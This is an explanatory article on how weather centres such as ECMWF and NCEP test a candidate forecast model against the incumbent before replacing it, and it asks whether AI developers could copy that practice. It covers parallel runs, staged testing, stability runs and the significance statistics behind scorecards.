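# Shadow deployment and parallel running as a gate for replacing trusted AI systems

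## What a parallel run is and how a weather forecast is made

In a parallel run, an organisation operates two versions of a system at once, gives both the same live inputs and compares the results, usually to decide whether the newer version should replace the older one. Weather centres do this whenever they replace the computer model behind their forecasts, because pilots, farmers and flood agencies keep using those forecasts during the change. AI developers also replace models that other people depend on, which raises the question of whether they could copy the weather centres' procedure.

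The incumbent is the model that people and other systems now rely on. The candidate is the new version its developers propose as a replacement. The gate is the fixed set of tests and approvals the candidate must pass before promotion, which is the switch from the incumbent to the candidate.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation based in Reading, England, made such a switch in 2026. The incumbent was Cycle 49r1 of the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the software that contains ECMWF's physics-based model, and the candidate was Cycle 50r1. The final phase of the parallel run began on 19 February, and ECMWF promoted the candidate on 12 May. During those twelve weeks or so, every user who receives forecasts in real time had to try out the candidate's data, but ECMWF barred them from using it in operational services or posting it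 on social media. ECMWF's staff call the two sides of such a run the operational suite, or o-suite, and the experimental suite, or e-suite (Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues, 2018, *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS*).

The second relevant centre is the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), part of the National Weather Service. NCEP runs its main global model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), four times a day to forecast up to 16 days ahead (Thomas, Meixner and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of the Next Global Forecast System*). Its Environmental Modeling Center (EMC) develops the GFS and, in spring 2026, was still working on the next candidate, version 17.

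### Kinds of side-by-side test

Software engineers have several ways to try a new version against an old one. They differ mainly in whose output people act on.

In a shadow run, or shadow deployment, both models process the live data but people act only on the incumbent's output. SE-ML's *Enable Shadow Deployment*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, recommends this for any production system, though it complicates the infrastructure. The weather centres' parallel runs are unusual shadow runs because outsiders can read the candidate's output before anyone may rely on it. EMC has long published graphics from its test runs so that forecasters in the field can comment. EMC's *Experimental and Parallel Model Runs* warns of these graphics that "in no way do they represent operational forecasts". A parallel run is not always a shadow run, since an organisation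 could let its staff read both outputs and act on whichever they preferred.

Replay, which weather centres call a retrospective run, means feeding recorded past inputs to the candidate. It can cover a whole year of weather without anyone having to wait a year. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, by Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, reported scores from more than 420 pairs of forecasts before the live run of that cycle began, with starting dates between May 2024 and July 2025. A replay does not show whether the candidate can handle live data, including gaps and faults, and still finish on time.

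An A/B test divides real users at random between two versions and compares the groups' results. Each request goes to only one version, so the comparison depends on the two groups being alike. A staged rollout, or canary release, uses the same kind of split mainly to limit damage. A small share of users gets the candidate first, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a faulty version fails on 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail.

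Rollback means returning to the incumbent system after a promotion goes wrong. It is quickest when the old system is still running. The cloud provider AWS describes one such arrangement, "blue/green" deployment, in which engineers keep two identical production environments and switch live traffic from one to the other.

| Method | Whose output people act on | Who is exposed if the candidate fails |
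| --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel run (general term) | Depends on the arrangement | Anyone who acts on the candidate's output |
| Shadow run | The incumbent's | Nobody directly |
| Replay | Neither; the events are past | Nobody |
| A/B test | Both, each for its own group | The group that has the candidate |
| Staged rollout | The candidate's for a small share of users, the incumbent's for the rest | That share, which grows at each stage |
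| Rollback | The incumbent's again | Everyone who used the candidate before the return |

### From observations to products

A weather forecast starts with an estimate of what the atmosphere is doing now. Forecasting centres base this estimate on observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The observations are plentiful, but they are unevenly distributed and contain errors, so a centre cannot just interpolate between them.

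A weather centre prepares the starting point for each forecast through data assimilation, which ECMWF's *Data assimilation* describes as a repeating cycle. The centre compares a short forecast from the previous round, called the background, with the observations that have come in since, and adjusts the model's state to reflect them. The adjusted state, called the analysis, is the centre's best estimate of the atmosphere at that moment. A new forecast starts from the analysis, and its first hours supply the background for the next round.

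The forecast model starts from the analysis and calculates forward in time. The IFS does this using the physics of moving air, heat and moisture. In the 2018 configuration that Buizza and colleagues describe, the high-resolution forecast divided the atmosphere into 137 layers, with grid points about 9 km apart. The model approximates anything smaller than the grid, such as an individual cloud. Since February 2025, ECMWF has also operationally run the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a forecast model trained on past data.

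The last step is to produce charts, data files, rainfall probabilities and cyclone tracks. Some of these products come straight from the model, while others go through a further statistical correction.

A change to the model alters the background, which alters the analysis and then the next forecast, so a small error can grow with each cycle. EMC lists this amplification among the things a parallel run has to check. The candidate therefore runs its own assimilation cycle. The "same inputs" that the two suites share are the observations, and each suite makes its own analysis from them.

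Even a very good analysis contains small errors, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, these can become large within days. An ensemble shows how much this matters on a particular day, which a single forecast cannot. It is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, usually with slight variations in the model as well. ECMWF issued its first operational forecasts in 1979 and its first ensembles in 1992, according to its *Fact sheet*. It now runs 51 forecasts at a time: one "control" from the best available starting point and 50 with small perturbations. The weather is fairly predictable when these forecasts stay close together, and less so when they scatter. The GFS, by contrast, is a single forecast.

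The two kinds need different tests. One day's temperature is enough to show whether a single forecast of 20 degrees was close. But if an ensemble gives a 70% chance of passing 20 degrees, one cooler day doesn't make it wrong. Meteorologists call an ensemble reliable if the temperature passes the threshold on about 70% of the occasions when it gives that probability, and checking this takes many forecasts. A candidate can also differ from the incumbent in its spread alone. Cycle 50r1 reduced the spread of the ensemble's near-surface winds by 15%, because Cycle 49r1 had been producing spurious extremes.

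### Why people trust the incumbent

"A good forecast that is not trusted is a worthless forecast," according to ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*. Forecasters can trust a model without believing it is right. The guide tells them not to follow the output blindly, and describes their daily work as largely assessing, combining and correcting it. They can do this because they have seen the current model go wrong many times, and forecasting centres help by publishing lists of known faults. For example, forecasters who know that the model has trouble with extreme cold in sheltered hollows can allow for it. *How can 2m temperature forecasts possibly go wrong?* (Hewson, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2025 ECMWF's forecasts were 20 to 25 degrees too warm at Combe Noire, a small basin in France where cold air collects.

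Promoting the candidate makes some of that experience obsolete. Suppose the incumbent runs two degrees too warm in a certain valley, and the local forecaster always subtracts two. If the candidate has no such bias and the forecaster keeps subtracting, the issued forecast will be two degrees too cold, even though the model has improved.

Other software also relies on the incumbent's output, and it will keep using a number after the number's meaning has changed. ECMWF's rainfall product ecPoint, for example, converts the model's average rainfall over a grid box into the range of amounts that a rain gauge somewhere in the box might record. To do so it sorts each case by type of weather, starting with the share of the rain that comes from convection, the rising air that produces showers and thunderstorms. Cycle 50r1 of the model now moves a proportion of the rain and snow, ordinarily 40%, out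 of the convection calculation and into the part of the model that deals with large-scale cloud. This made rainfall patterns more realistic, and showers that form over the sea now travel inland as they should. But "convective precipitation" no longer measured the same thing, and high convective shares became much rarer. ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026) reports that the sorting scheme therefore had to be rebuilt, and that it went from about 400 weather types to about 1,400.

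The AIFS also depends on the IFS, because it starts its forecasts from IFS analyses. ECMWF adapted a new version of the AIFS to the analyses from Cycle 50r1 and promoted both on the same day. Regional weather models also rely on global ones for the conditions at their boundaries, and ECMWF makes extra runs at 06 and 18 UTC to supply them.

Sometimes the dependence is as simple as a file name. With Cycle 50r1, the names of certain data files changed to begin with D instead of E, so a program that searches for the old name finds nothing, however good the forecast inside. A product can also disappear altogether. On 3 November 2026 the US National Weather Service retired its text tables of winds and temperatures aloft for the United States, which pilots use to plan flights. According to AIN's *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3* (2026), the cause was the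 retirement of the NAM, an older regional model that had supplied the data.

A candidate can therefore be more accurate than the incumbent and still do harm on the day of the switch. For this reason, ECMWF uses its parallel run both to score the forecasts and to give users time to find out what will break.

### Why weather suits the comparison

Weather forecasting has two advantages for comparing models. Forecasts can be checked soon after they are made: a forecast for Thursday can be scored on Thursday, and even the longest medium-range forecast can be scored in about two weeks. Both models also forecast the same days. If a centre instead compared the candidate's record in May with the incumbent's in April, a calm May would make the candidate look better than it is. Google's engineers give a similar warning about before-and-after comparisons of software.

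The second advantage is that the forecast does not change the weather. Many predictions affect what they predict. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast, unlike a forecast of natural events, would alter what it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two modern examples. When a video service predicts that a viewer will like a film, it displays the film prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a navigation service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there and the road fills up.

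Their mathematics shows exactly what a shadow run measures. Call the incumbent φ and the candidate θ. Let D(φ) stand for the situations that arise while the incumbent is in use, and D(θ) for those that would arise after promotion. Risk is a model's average error over a set of situations. The candidate's error once in use is then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term on the right is the candidate's error in the situations that arise under the incumbent, which a shadow run can estimate. The bracketed term is the part of the error that exists only because promoting the candidate changes the situations it handles, so a shadow run cannot observe it. For weather, D(θ) and D(φ) are the same, so the bracketed term is zero. A storm warning may change how many people are hurt, but it does not affect the storm. For a language model in conversation, the term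 is not zero, because each reply influences what the user types next.

The scoring is simple in outline. Suppose two models forecast Thursday's afternoon temperature in degrees Celsius at four stations. The figures are invented.

| Station | Incumbent | Candidate | Measured | Incumbent's error | Candidate's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coast | 18 | 20 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| City | 24 | 23 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
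| Hills | 15 | 17 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Valley | 19 | 16 | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | | | | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The candidate is more accurate on average but much less accurate in the valley. One day is very little evidence, so a centre repeats the comparison over hundreds of forecasts and many variables. The error in the valley is still worth investigating, whatever the average result, because it may be due to a fault or bad luck.

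ECMWF encountered a real case in June 2019, when Cycle 46r1 was the candidate. The o-suite and e-suite forecasts that started at midday on 9 June differed by about 6 degrees at Reading. Hewson traces the gap to "cold bubbles", small patches where the new cycle made the air far too cold, in places about 10 degrees colder than the ground beneath it. They formed only where rain had recently fallen. ECMWF discovered the problem on the day of promotion and fixed it by reversing one of the cycle's changes to the model physics.

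## The stages of testing, from a single change to the parallel run

ECMWF found the cold bubbles in Cycle 46r1 at the end of a process that normally takes nine to twelve months. By the time the parallel run, the last stage, begins, scientists have tested perhaps a hundred separate changes to the forecasting system and combined the ones they want to keep into a single candidate. *The ECMWF research to operations (R2O) process* (Buizza, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) outlines the steps. Buizza and colleagues (2018) described them more fully, including the resources each kind of test needs.

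ECMWF divides the work into three phases. "Resolution" in the table means the fineness of the model's grid.

| Phase | What happens | Usual length in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha, stage 0 | Scientists try out their own changes | No fixed length |
| Alpha, stage 1 | They test changes singly, then in groups, at low resolution | About two months |
| Alpha, stage 2 | A team builds the candidate step by step, still at low resolution | About two months |
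| Alpha, stage 3 | Researchers test the whole candidate at full resolution | About two months |
| Beta | Operational staff run the candidate beside the incumbent and correct faults | About two months |
| Release candidate | ECMWF freezes the candidate, and users test its data | One month, or three for a major change |

### One change at a time

An upgrade starts as a collection of unrelated projects. One scientist may have a better treatment of snow, while another may have found a way to use more satellite data. Each works on a separate copy of the code and, in stage 0, tests it in whatever way seems best. ECMWF provides some quick automatic checks, which run the model for a few time steps on a very coarse grid and finish within seconds. These catch code that fails to build or crashes immediately, but they don't test whether the forecasts will improve.

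Stage 1 begins when ECMWF fixes the content of the previous cycle. It does this several months before promoting that cycle, so work on successive upgrades overlaps. ECMWF first runs control experiments, which are forecasts from the system without the new changes. They cover the most recent summer and winter, for both the single forecast and the ensemble. Each scientist then runs forecasts for the same dates with one change added and compares the results with the controls.

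In 2018 these tests had about 29 km between grid points, while the operational single forecast had 9 km and the ensemble 18 km. The controls use the same coarse grid as the tests, so that the effect of the grid isn't mistaken for the effect of the new code. Tests cover at least two seasons, because a change that improves forecasts in July may make them worse in January. Scientists add spring or autumn when needed, for instance to check a change to how snow melts. The ensemble tests use 21 forecasts at a time instead of 51, and start one set every eight days over a year instead of two sets a day.

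Managers then choose which changes go forward, and scientists combine them by theme, so that about 100 changes become ten packages or fewer. The packages need their own tests because changes that work well separately can interfere with each other. Suppose the model is half a degree too warm over land, and two teams each find a way to cool it by half a degree. Either change on its own removes the error, but together they make the model half a degree too cold.

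In stage 2 a team adds the packages to the candidate one at a time and tests each new version against the same summer and winter controls. If the scores drop after the team adds a package, the cause is probably that package or its interaction with the earlier ones. In their 2017 account, Buizza and colleagues gave this as the reason for building up gradually. Adding everything at once would be quicker, but a bad result would then have a hundred possible causes.

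### What a realistic test costs

ECMWF tests the whole candidate at full resolution only in stage 3, because such tests use almost as much computing time as producing the real forecasts. Buizza and colleagues compared each kind of experiment with its operational equivalent in node-hours. A node-hour is one hour's use of a node, one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer.

| Experiment | Node-hours per day | Operational equivalent | Share |
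| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single forecast and its analysis, low resolution | 88 | 1,303 | 7% |
| Ensemble of 21, low resolution | 485 | 5,277 | 9% |
| Single forecast and its analysis, full resolution | 759 | 1,303 | 58% |
| Ensemble of 51, full resolution | 4,838 | 5,277 | 92% |

Even on the same grid, a research run is cheaper than an operational one, since nobody needs the result by a deadline. But the step from low to full resolution is steep. Buizza and colleagues estimated the cost of the full ensemble by scaling up the small one:

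485 × (51 / 21) × (639 / 399)³ ≈ 4,838

The first fraction accounts for the extra forecasts. The numbers 639 and 399 measure how fine the two grids are, so the operational grid is 1.6 times as fine as the test grid. This ratio is cubed because a finer grid needs more points in both horizontal directions and a shorter time step. The operational grid therefore takes about 4.1 times as much computation to run.

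If ECMWF tested each of the 100 changes separately at full resolution, with both a single forecast and an ensemble, each day of weather would take about 85 times as much computing as the operational forecasts in the table. ECMWF has far less than that available. In 2018 its operational work used nearly 20% of the daily node-hours on one of its two computer clusters, and about 85% of the usable nodes at the busiest time. So it uses tests that need little computing to discard and combine changes, and saves the more demanding ones for a single candidate.

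Tests that need less computing also let researchers cover many more days of weather with the same resources, which helps them tell a small improvement from luck. For Cycle 50r1, ECMWF scored the candidate's ensemble on a little over 117 sets of forecasts, according to Polichtchouk and colleagues, and the single forecast, which takes less computing, on more than 420.

ECMWF has to limit its testing of longer forecasts even further. To interpret a forecast for the coming month, it has to know how the same version of the model behaves in general, so it reruns forecasts for dates over the past 20 years. In 2018, a year's production of these "reforecasts" took as much computing as about 33,000 individual 15-day forecasts. Before promoting a candidate, ECMWF ran only a reduced set, equivalent to about 1,100 forecasts. It could evaluate the complete set only after the candidate was in use.

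### Faults that appear late

Tests that need little computing time are useful only if their results predict what the larger tests would find. Buizza and colleagues judged in 2018 that the approach was broadly successful, since ECMWF's forecasts had continued to improve. They also acknowledged its main weakness, that some faults appear only at full resolution. A small, intense storm may look quite different on a 9 km grid than on a 29 km one, and so may a mistake in the code that handles it. Researchers first see such a fault in stage 3, when the candidate contains about 100 contributions, and have to work out which one caused it. Problems at this stage contributed to a three-month delay for Cycle 43r3 in 2017.

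ECMWF runs some full-resolution tests earlier when scientists expect a change to behave differently on the operational grid or to increase the computation required by more than about 2%. This helps with effects that someone has anticipated, but not with unexpected ones.

In 2018, ECMWF ran 25 slightly different versions of its data assimilation side by side to estimate the uncertainty in its analysis. These runs took 3,761 node-hours a day, more than any other operational task listed, so researchers tested them only at the end of the alpha phase. Buizza and colleagues concluded that this left too much risk of late surprises, so ECMWF developed a smaller set of ten for earlier tests.

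Researchers did not test some products. For example, the department that produces the operational forecasts checked simulated satellite images only after the researchers had finished. Staff had sometimes spotted errors in specialised products very late, or even after promotion.

### The handover

At the end of stage 3, ECMWF declares the new cycle, and the Research Department hands it to the Forecast Department. The two departments run the model in quite different conditions. A research experiment usually works through past dates, and scientists can stop it and make changes. An operational run uses the latest observations, has one fixed configuration and follows a tight timetable. Under ECMWF's guidelines, operational documentation should be clear enough for "a stressed person at 3am". *Modernisation of the Integrated Forecasting System* (Sleigh, Bennet and colleagues, 2025) reports that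 differences between the two environments have often caused unexpected problems during the handover.

At the start of the beta phase, the operational staff therefore run the candidate in the e-suite and compare its output with that of the full-resolution research experiment. The two outputs must be bit-identical, meaning that every binary digit is the same.

The files need to match exactly because, in a chaotic model, a difference in the last decimal place can soon produce a visibly different forecast. Staff would then have no easy way to tell a harmless rounding difference from a wrong setting. The work is much slower when an exact match is impossible. For instance, code adapted for a new type of processor may produce forecasts that are just as good but not identical. Sleigh and colleagues explain that ECMWF has no automatic test for such a change, so somebody has to run an experiment for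 about a month and assess the results by hand.

A bit-identical result proves that the handover has changed nothing, but not that the candidate is good, since the e-suite will also reproduce the research version's faults. The Forecast Department therefore evaluates the candidate itself, independently of the developers. Its analysts also compare the live parallel run with a report on what ECMWF expected, based on the research experiments. If the two disagree, something may have gone wrong in the handover that the exact comparison did not cover.

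The research experiment also gives the e-suite a warm start. Satellite instruments have systematic errors, and the assimilation system continually estimates the correction each one needs. These corrections take months to settle, as do the system's estimates of the model's own errors. An e-suite that started without them would make poorer forecasts at first, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the candidate. ECMWF avoids much of this by starting from an earlier experiment that has already settled at the same or a similar resolution, though in 2018 Buizza and colleagues still regarded the best method as an open question. The ocean takes even longer. ECMWF needed about ten months to reconstruct ocean states from 1975 to 2015 for the system it was then using.

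Once the e-suite is running beside the o-suite, staff continue to find and correct faults. They may restart the e-suite and may still make a few changes that affect the forecasts, if they document them. Users receive some of the data but should not yet rely on it for their own tests.

ECMWF is also trying to make the handover less abrupt. Sleigh and colleagues describe plans for a "d-suite", or development suite, a complete working copy of the operational system. Developers could use it to see how their code behaves in operational conditions well before it reaches an e-suite. Workshop slides from ECMWF (2025) show the d-suite running in real time, with software that installs new versions automatically but stops at certain points for human approval.

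### The frozen candidate

In the release-candidate phase, ECMWF freezes the code, barring any change that alters the model's results. Otherwise, users might adapt their software to one version and then receive another, and the scores from the parallel run would mix results from both. The e-suite now runs at or close to real time, and users have access to all its data. This phase lasts at least four weeks, or about three months for a change of resolution, to give users more time to adapt.

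These phases are still in use, though ECMWF now plans one major cycle a year, whereas in 2018 it released one or two. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) gives the timetable for the latest candidate. After an alpha phase in the summer of 2025, ECMWF declared the cycle ready in September. In the beta phase, the e-suite ran through past dates until it caught up with the present, then continued in real time. The release-candidate phase started in February 2026, about five months after the declaration, compared with the two months Buizza and colleagues described. ECMWF had announced in December 2025 that the final phase would begin in late January, and it had first planned the promotion for April.

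The candidate, Cycle 50r1, included all the scientific changes from Cycle 49r2, a version ECMWF had prepared for seasonal forecasts and reconstructions of past weather. Those changes had therefore been through some tests before work on Cycle 50r1 was complete.

Cycle 50r1 kept its predecessor's resolution, so under the 2018 rules the final phase needed only four weeks. ECMWF promised at least two months and gave users about twelve weeks. The upgrade changed file names and data settings as well as the forecasts, and ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (2026) warned users that it could "critically impact your processing chains".

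ECMWF delivered the test data through a separate system and labelled the files by version number, 80 for Cycle 50r1 and 105 for the new AIFS, so that users could tell them from operational files. Many users could edit a test copy of their data order and send themselves files from it. When they were satisfied, they turned on a switch labelled "Ready to Migrate", and the test order became the real one on the day of promotion. If the switch was off, ECMWF kept the old order and made only the compulsory changes. ECMWF's staff sent customers on the simpler service plans a batch of test files, and the customers confirmed that it worked.

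To protect its network, ECMWF sent the test files in the gaps between operational deliveries, so they could arrive up to two days late. Users could check the files' content and whether their programs read the new format correctly, but not whether their products would be ready on time.

The parallel run also let meteorologists compare forecasts of particular events, which can reveal differences that don't show up in an average score. Chevallier and colleagues compared the two suites' rainfall forecasts for Latvia and Lithuania on 24 August 2025 and for Wales on 1 September. In both cases the candidate carried showers further inland, as its developers had intended. In January and February 2026, sea ice in the Baltic grew faster in the candidate than in the incumbent. The comparison included a snowstorm that struck the United States on 22 and 23 February, a few days before ECMWF's webinar on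 the candidate.

Some faults still came to light only after the promotion on 12 May. Users reported several of them on ECMWF's forum:

- The map grid in the new version of the AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, started at 0° longitude instead of 180°. Software that assumed the old layout would have put the weather on the wrong side of the world. ECMWF described this as an unintended side effect of the implementation and restored the old layout the next day.
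- The average of the AIFS ensemble was missing for forecasts more than ten days ahead. ECMWF regenerated the data.
- Some air-quality files had the word "test" in their names where users' programs expected "prod".

In each case the fault was in how the data was packaged, not in the weather forecast. The new AIFS had been in its release-candidate phase for only four weeks, but more time might not have helped. Users had been receiving the candidate's data through a test system, and a fault may appear only when staff connect the candidate to the real one. The test data also differed from the final product in at least one way, since it included AIFS forecasts of snow depth, which ECMWF had planned to offer but then dropped.

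### NCEP's two 30-day runs

NCEP tests whether a candidate's forecasts are good separately from whether it runs reliably, while ECMWF's parallel run tests both together. NCEP's *Environmental Equivalence 2 (EE2) Consolidated Document* (2018) specifies the sequence of tests. NCEP still lists EE2 as the document that governs the move from research to operations, alongside a newer version of its technical standards for code.

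The developers, who for the GFS are the staff of EMC, build the candidate, and NCEP Central Operations (NCO) runs the production computers. Six to eighteen months before the planned promotion, the developers write a charter that explains the proposed changes, expected benefits, risks, test plan and funding source. About six months before promotion, they meet NCO to review the computing needs and any faults that remain from the previous upgrade.

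The developers then freeze the candidate for the science evaluation. They run it on live data and, ideally, on past seasons. Forecasters and other users, inside and outside the National Weather Service, judge the results. If there isn't enough computing power for several full seasons, they can ask for particular past cases, such as a storm that matters to their region. The evaluation lasts at least 30 days, and considerably longer for a major change such as the replacement of the GFS's core in 2019. The past cases matter because 30 days of live forecasts would contain few examples of rare weather.

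If managers approve the scientific results, the developers hand the code to NCO for technical tests. The developers must already have run a fixed list of these tests, and NCO repeats them. They include:

- stopping the model, restarting it and checking that it gives the same results;
- running the same job twice, and then with a different arrangement of processors, to see whether the outputs are bit-identical;
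- running the most expensive job on the proposed number of nodes, on twice as many and on half as many;
- trying awkward cases, such as a hurricane that crosses the International Date Line, where the longitude jumps from 180° east to 180° west.

NCO also looks for memory leaks, which are faults that make a program use more and more memory until it fails, and checks what happens when input data is missing. If an essential file is absent, the program must stop with a clear error message. If the forecast can continue at lower quality, the program must record a warning. Any job that takes longer than 15 minutes must be able to resume from where it stopped.

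About five weeks before the planned promotion, NCO starts the 30-day stability run. The candidate now runs in its production configuration, and NCO checks that every job finishes, that the products come out correctly and on time, and that the systems that use them still work. NCO is no longer testing whether the candidate's forecasts are better. If any problem appears, the developers or NCO's staff fix it and the 30 days start again.

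Under the restart rule, the version NCO promotes has run for 30 days without a known problem. Without the rule, staff could correct a fault on day 29 and promote code that had run for one day. A correction can introduce a new fault, so the earlier 28 days would be weak evidence about the corrected version.

How much does a clean month prove? Suppose a fault has the same chance p of appearing on any day, independently of the other days. The chance that it stays hidden for the whole run is

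(1 − p)³⁰

A fault that appears on one day in 20, on average, has a 21% chance of staying hidden during the stability run, and one that appears on one day in 200 has an 86% chance. The run is therefore likely to reveal frequent faults but not rare ones. A fault that depends on the season may have no chance of appearing. NCEP's tests with missing data and awkward storms partly make up for this, because staff create unusual conditions deliberately instead of waiting for them.

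A candidate can pass one run and fail the other. NCEP's stability run would stop a candidate that forecasts well but crashes every tenth day, and evaluators should notice during the science evaluation if a candidate that never crashes forecasts too much rain. Keeping the two runs separate takes time, however. *Communicating NCEP Model Upgrades* (Klemmer, 2018) put NCO's part of the process alone at up to 15 weeks. NCO upgraded about 25 models a year, so it could easily have had several upgrades in progress at once.

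### Systems that use the candidate's output

A stability run of the GFS alone would miss many possible failures, because other NCEP models and products, which NCEP calls downstream systems, use its output as input. As with ECMWF's upgrades, these systems can crash or produce worse results without an obvious sign, even when the candidate itself works correctly.

NCEP therefore asks the developers to give test data to the people in charge of each downstream system as soon as possible after the freeze. Those people should run their own system from start to finish on the candidate's output, preferably a month or two before the developers hand over the code. If the downstream system needs changes, NCO can install them on the same day as the candidate. This happened in July 2017, when an upgrade of the GFS required significant changes to the NAM regional model.

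Downstream teams may make only the changes their systems need to keep working, and these changes are exempt from the full upgrade process. A team that wants to add its own improvements normally has to go through the whole process, so that NCO's staff can concentrate on the main candidate.

For a model with only a few downstream systems, NCO can run all of them beside the incumbent versions for an extended period. The GFS has too many downstream systems for that, so a major GFS upgrade requires a test of the full production suite, in which NCO runs the candidate together with everything else it normally produces.

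All this depends on knowing which systems are downstream. NCO keeps a table of the connections between its models, but EE2 acknowledges that developers can more easily list what their model depends on than what depends on it. There are even more downstream systems outside NCEP, and no one has a complete list of them. NCO runs a separate public website with live data from the candidate for these outside users, who have to do the testing themselves.

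## How the scorecard works and how much data it needs

While users check that their software can read the candidate's data, the weather centre ECMWF checks whether the forecasts have improved. It collects the evidence in a scorecard, a table that compares the candidate with the incumbent for each variable, region and forecast range. Two versions of a weather model never score exactly the same, even if neither is better, so the scorecard also has to show which differences are probably not due to chance.

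### Reading a card

Each row of a scorecard is a variable, such as temperature or wind, at one height. Meteorologists label heights by air pressure in hectopascals (hPa), which falls with height. 850 hPa is about 1.5 km above sea level, 500 hPa about 5.5 km, and 250 hPa about 10 km. Each column is one type of score for one region. Each cell contains a line of symbols, one for each forecast day.

On the card for Cycle 43r3, which Buizza and colleagues reproduced in 2017, an upward green triangle means that the candidate had smaller errors than the incumbent, and a downward red one means that it had larger errors. A solid triangle marks a difference that is significant at the 99.7% level, and an unfilled one marks a difference that is significant only at 95%. This invented extract works in the same way, with a dot for "no significant difference":

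| | Northern Hemisphere, days 1 to 6 | Tropics, days 1 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature, 850 hPa | ▲▲▲△△· | ··▽▽▼▼ |
| Wind, 250 hPa | ·△···· | ▲▲△△·· |

Here the candidate forecasts temperature better in the Northern Hemisphere for the first five days, but worse in the tropics from day 3. The single triangle for Northern Hemisphere wind on day 2 is weak evidence, because a large scorecard will contain a few isolated triangles by chance.

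A difference between the two models is "significant at 95%" if a difference at least that large would turn up in no more than 5% of tests if the models were equally good. At the 99.7% level, the limit is 0.3%. Significance at 95% does not mean that the candidate has a 95% chance of being better.

ECMWF has changed its scorecard colours, so readers have to check the legend each time. Blue meant "less variable" in one column of the 43r3 card but means "better" on the card for Cycle 50r1. Green meant "better" in 2017 but means "less variable" on ECMWF's *Scorecard* for the new AIFS, from May 2026. The 50r1 card also has a pale shade for differences that reach only the 50% level. If the two models were equally good, about half the cells would reach that level by chance, so a single pale cell is almost no evidence of a difference. Polichtchouk and colleagues describe the card as predominantly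 blue, but the darker symbols are much better evidence than the overall colour.

### Three kinds of score

The most common score is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. For one forecast over a region, it is

RMSE = √( Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − aᵢ)² )

Here fᵢ is the forecast at grid point i, and aᵢ is the analysis or observation treated as the truth. The weights wᵢ are proportional to the area around each point and add up to 1. Squaring makes large errors count for more. Errors of 2 degrees at two equally weighted points give an RMSE of 2, while errors of 1 and 3 degrees give 2.24, although the average error is the same.

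The anomaly correlation coefficient, or ACC, measures whether the forecast has its highs and lows in the right places. An anomaly is the difference from the normal value for the place and time of year, cᵢ:

ACC = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − cᵢ)(aᵢ − cᵢ) / √( Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − cᵢ)² × Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − cᵢ)² )

A perfect forecast scores 1, or 100%. According to ECMWF, a forecast that scores 50% has an error as large as if forecasters had predicted the normal weather for the date. At about 80%, the forecast has some skill with large-scale patterns.

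An ensemble needs a score that takes its spread into account, and ECMWF mainly uses the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

F(x) is the share of the ensemble's forecasts at or below the value x. H(x) is 0 if x is below the measured value and 1 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore zero if every forecast is exactly right, and it grows as more forecasts fall further from the measured value. For an ensemble with one member, the CRPS is the size of the error.

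Suppose one ensemble forecasts temperatures of 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and a narrower one forecasts 19, 20 and 21. If the measured temperature is 21, the wide ensemble has a CRPS of 0.78 and the narrow one 0.56 (lower is better). If the temperature reaches 24, the wide ensemble scores 3.11 and the narrow one 3.56. The narrow ensemble therefore scores better only when the measured temperature is close to its forecasts.

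Rainfall has its own score because most places are dry on most days and a few have downpours. ECMWF's score, SEEPS, sorts rainfall amounts into dry, light and heavy, with boundaries that depend on the local climate.

### Comparing the same days

Forecast errors depend heavily on the weather. Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, measured this using 1,885 forecasts from one version of ECMWF's model, started between January 2011 and July 2013. The main score was the RMSE of the 500 hPa height, the altitude at which the pressure falls to 500 hPa. This height shows the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. Five days ahead, the error over the Northern Hemisphere reached 65 metres in winter and sometimes fell to 20 metres in summer. A typical change to the model alters this error by a fraction of a metre.

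A paired test removes most of the effect of the weather. For each forecast i, analysts subtract the incumbent's error from the candidate's error for the same day:

dᵢ = candidate's errorᵢ − incumbent's errorᵢ

A stormy week makes forecasting harder for both models, so most of its effect cancels out. The test then compares the average difference, d̄, with the amount of variation:

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

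Here, n is the number of forecasts and s is the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from one forecast to the next. With a large sample, a t-value beyond about ±2 (more precisely, ±1.96) is significant at the 95% level, and one beyond about ±3 is significant at the 99.7% level.

The formula assumes that each difference is a separate piece of evidence. But weather patterns last for days, and a model that handles one of them well on Monday will often do so again on Tuesday. Thirty consecutive days therefore contain less information than thirty days picked at random from several years. If r is the correlation between one day's difference and the next, the effective sample size is approximately

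n_eff = n (1 − r) / (1 + r)

The analyst uses n_eff instead of n to calculate t. n_eff equals n, the number of days, when r = 0 and is a third of the number of days when r = 0.5.

Suppose a candidate reduces the error by 0.5% on average, the daily differences have a standard deviation of 2.4%, and r is 0.3.

| Days compared | Effective sample size | Uncertainty of the average (s / √n_eff) | t-value |
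| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 16 | 0.60% | 0.8 |
| 180 | 97 | 0.24% | 2.05 |

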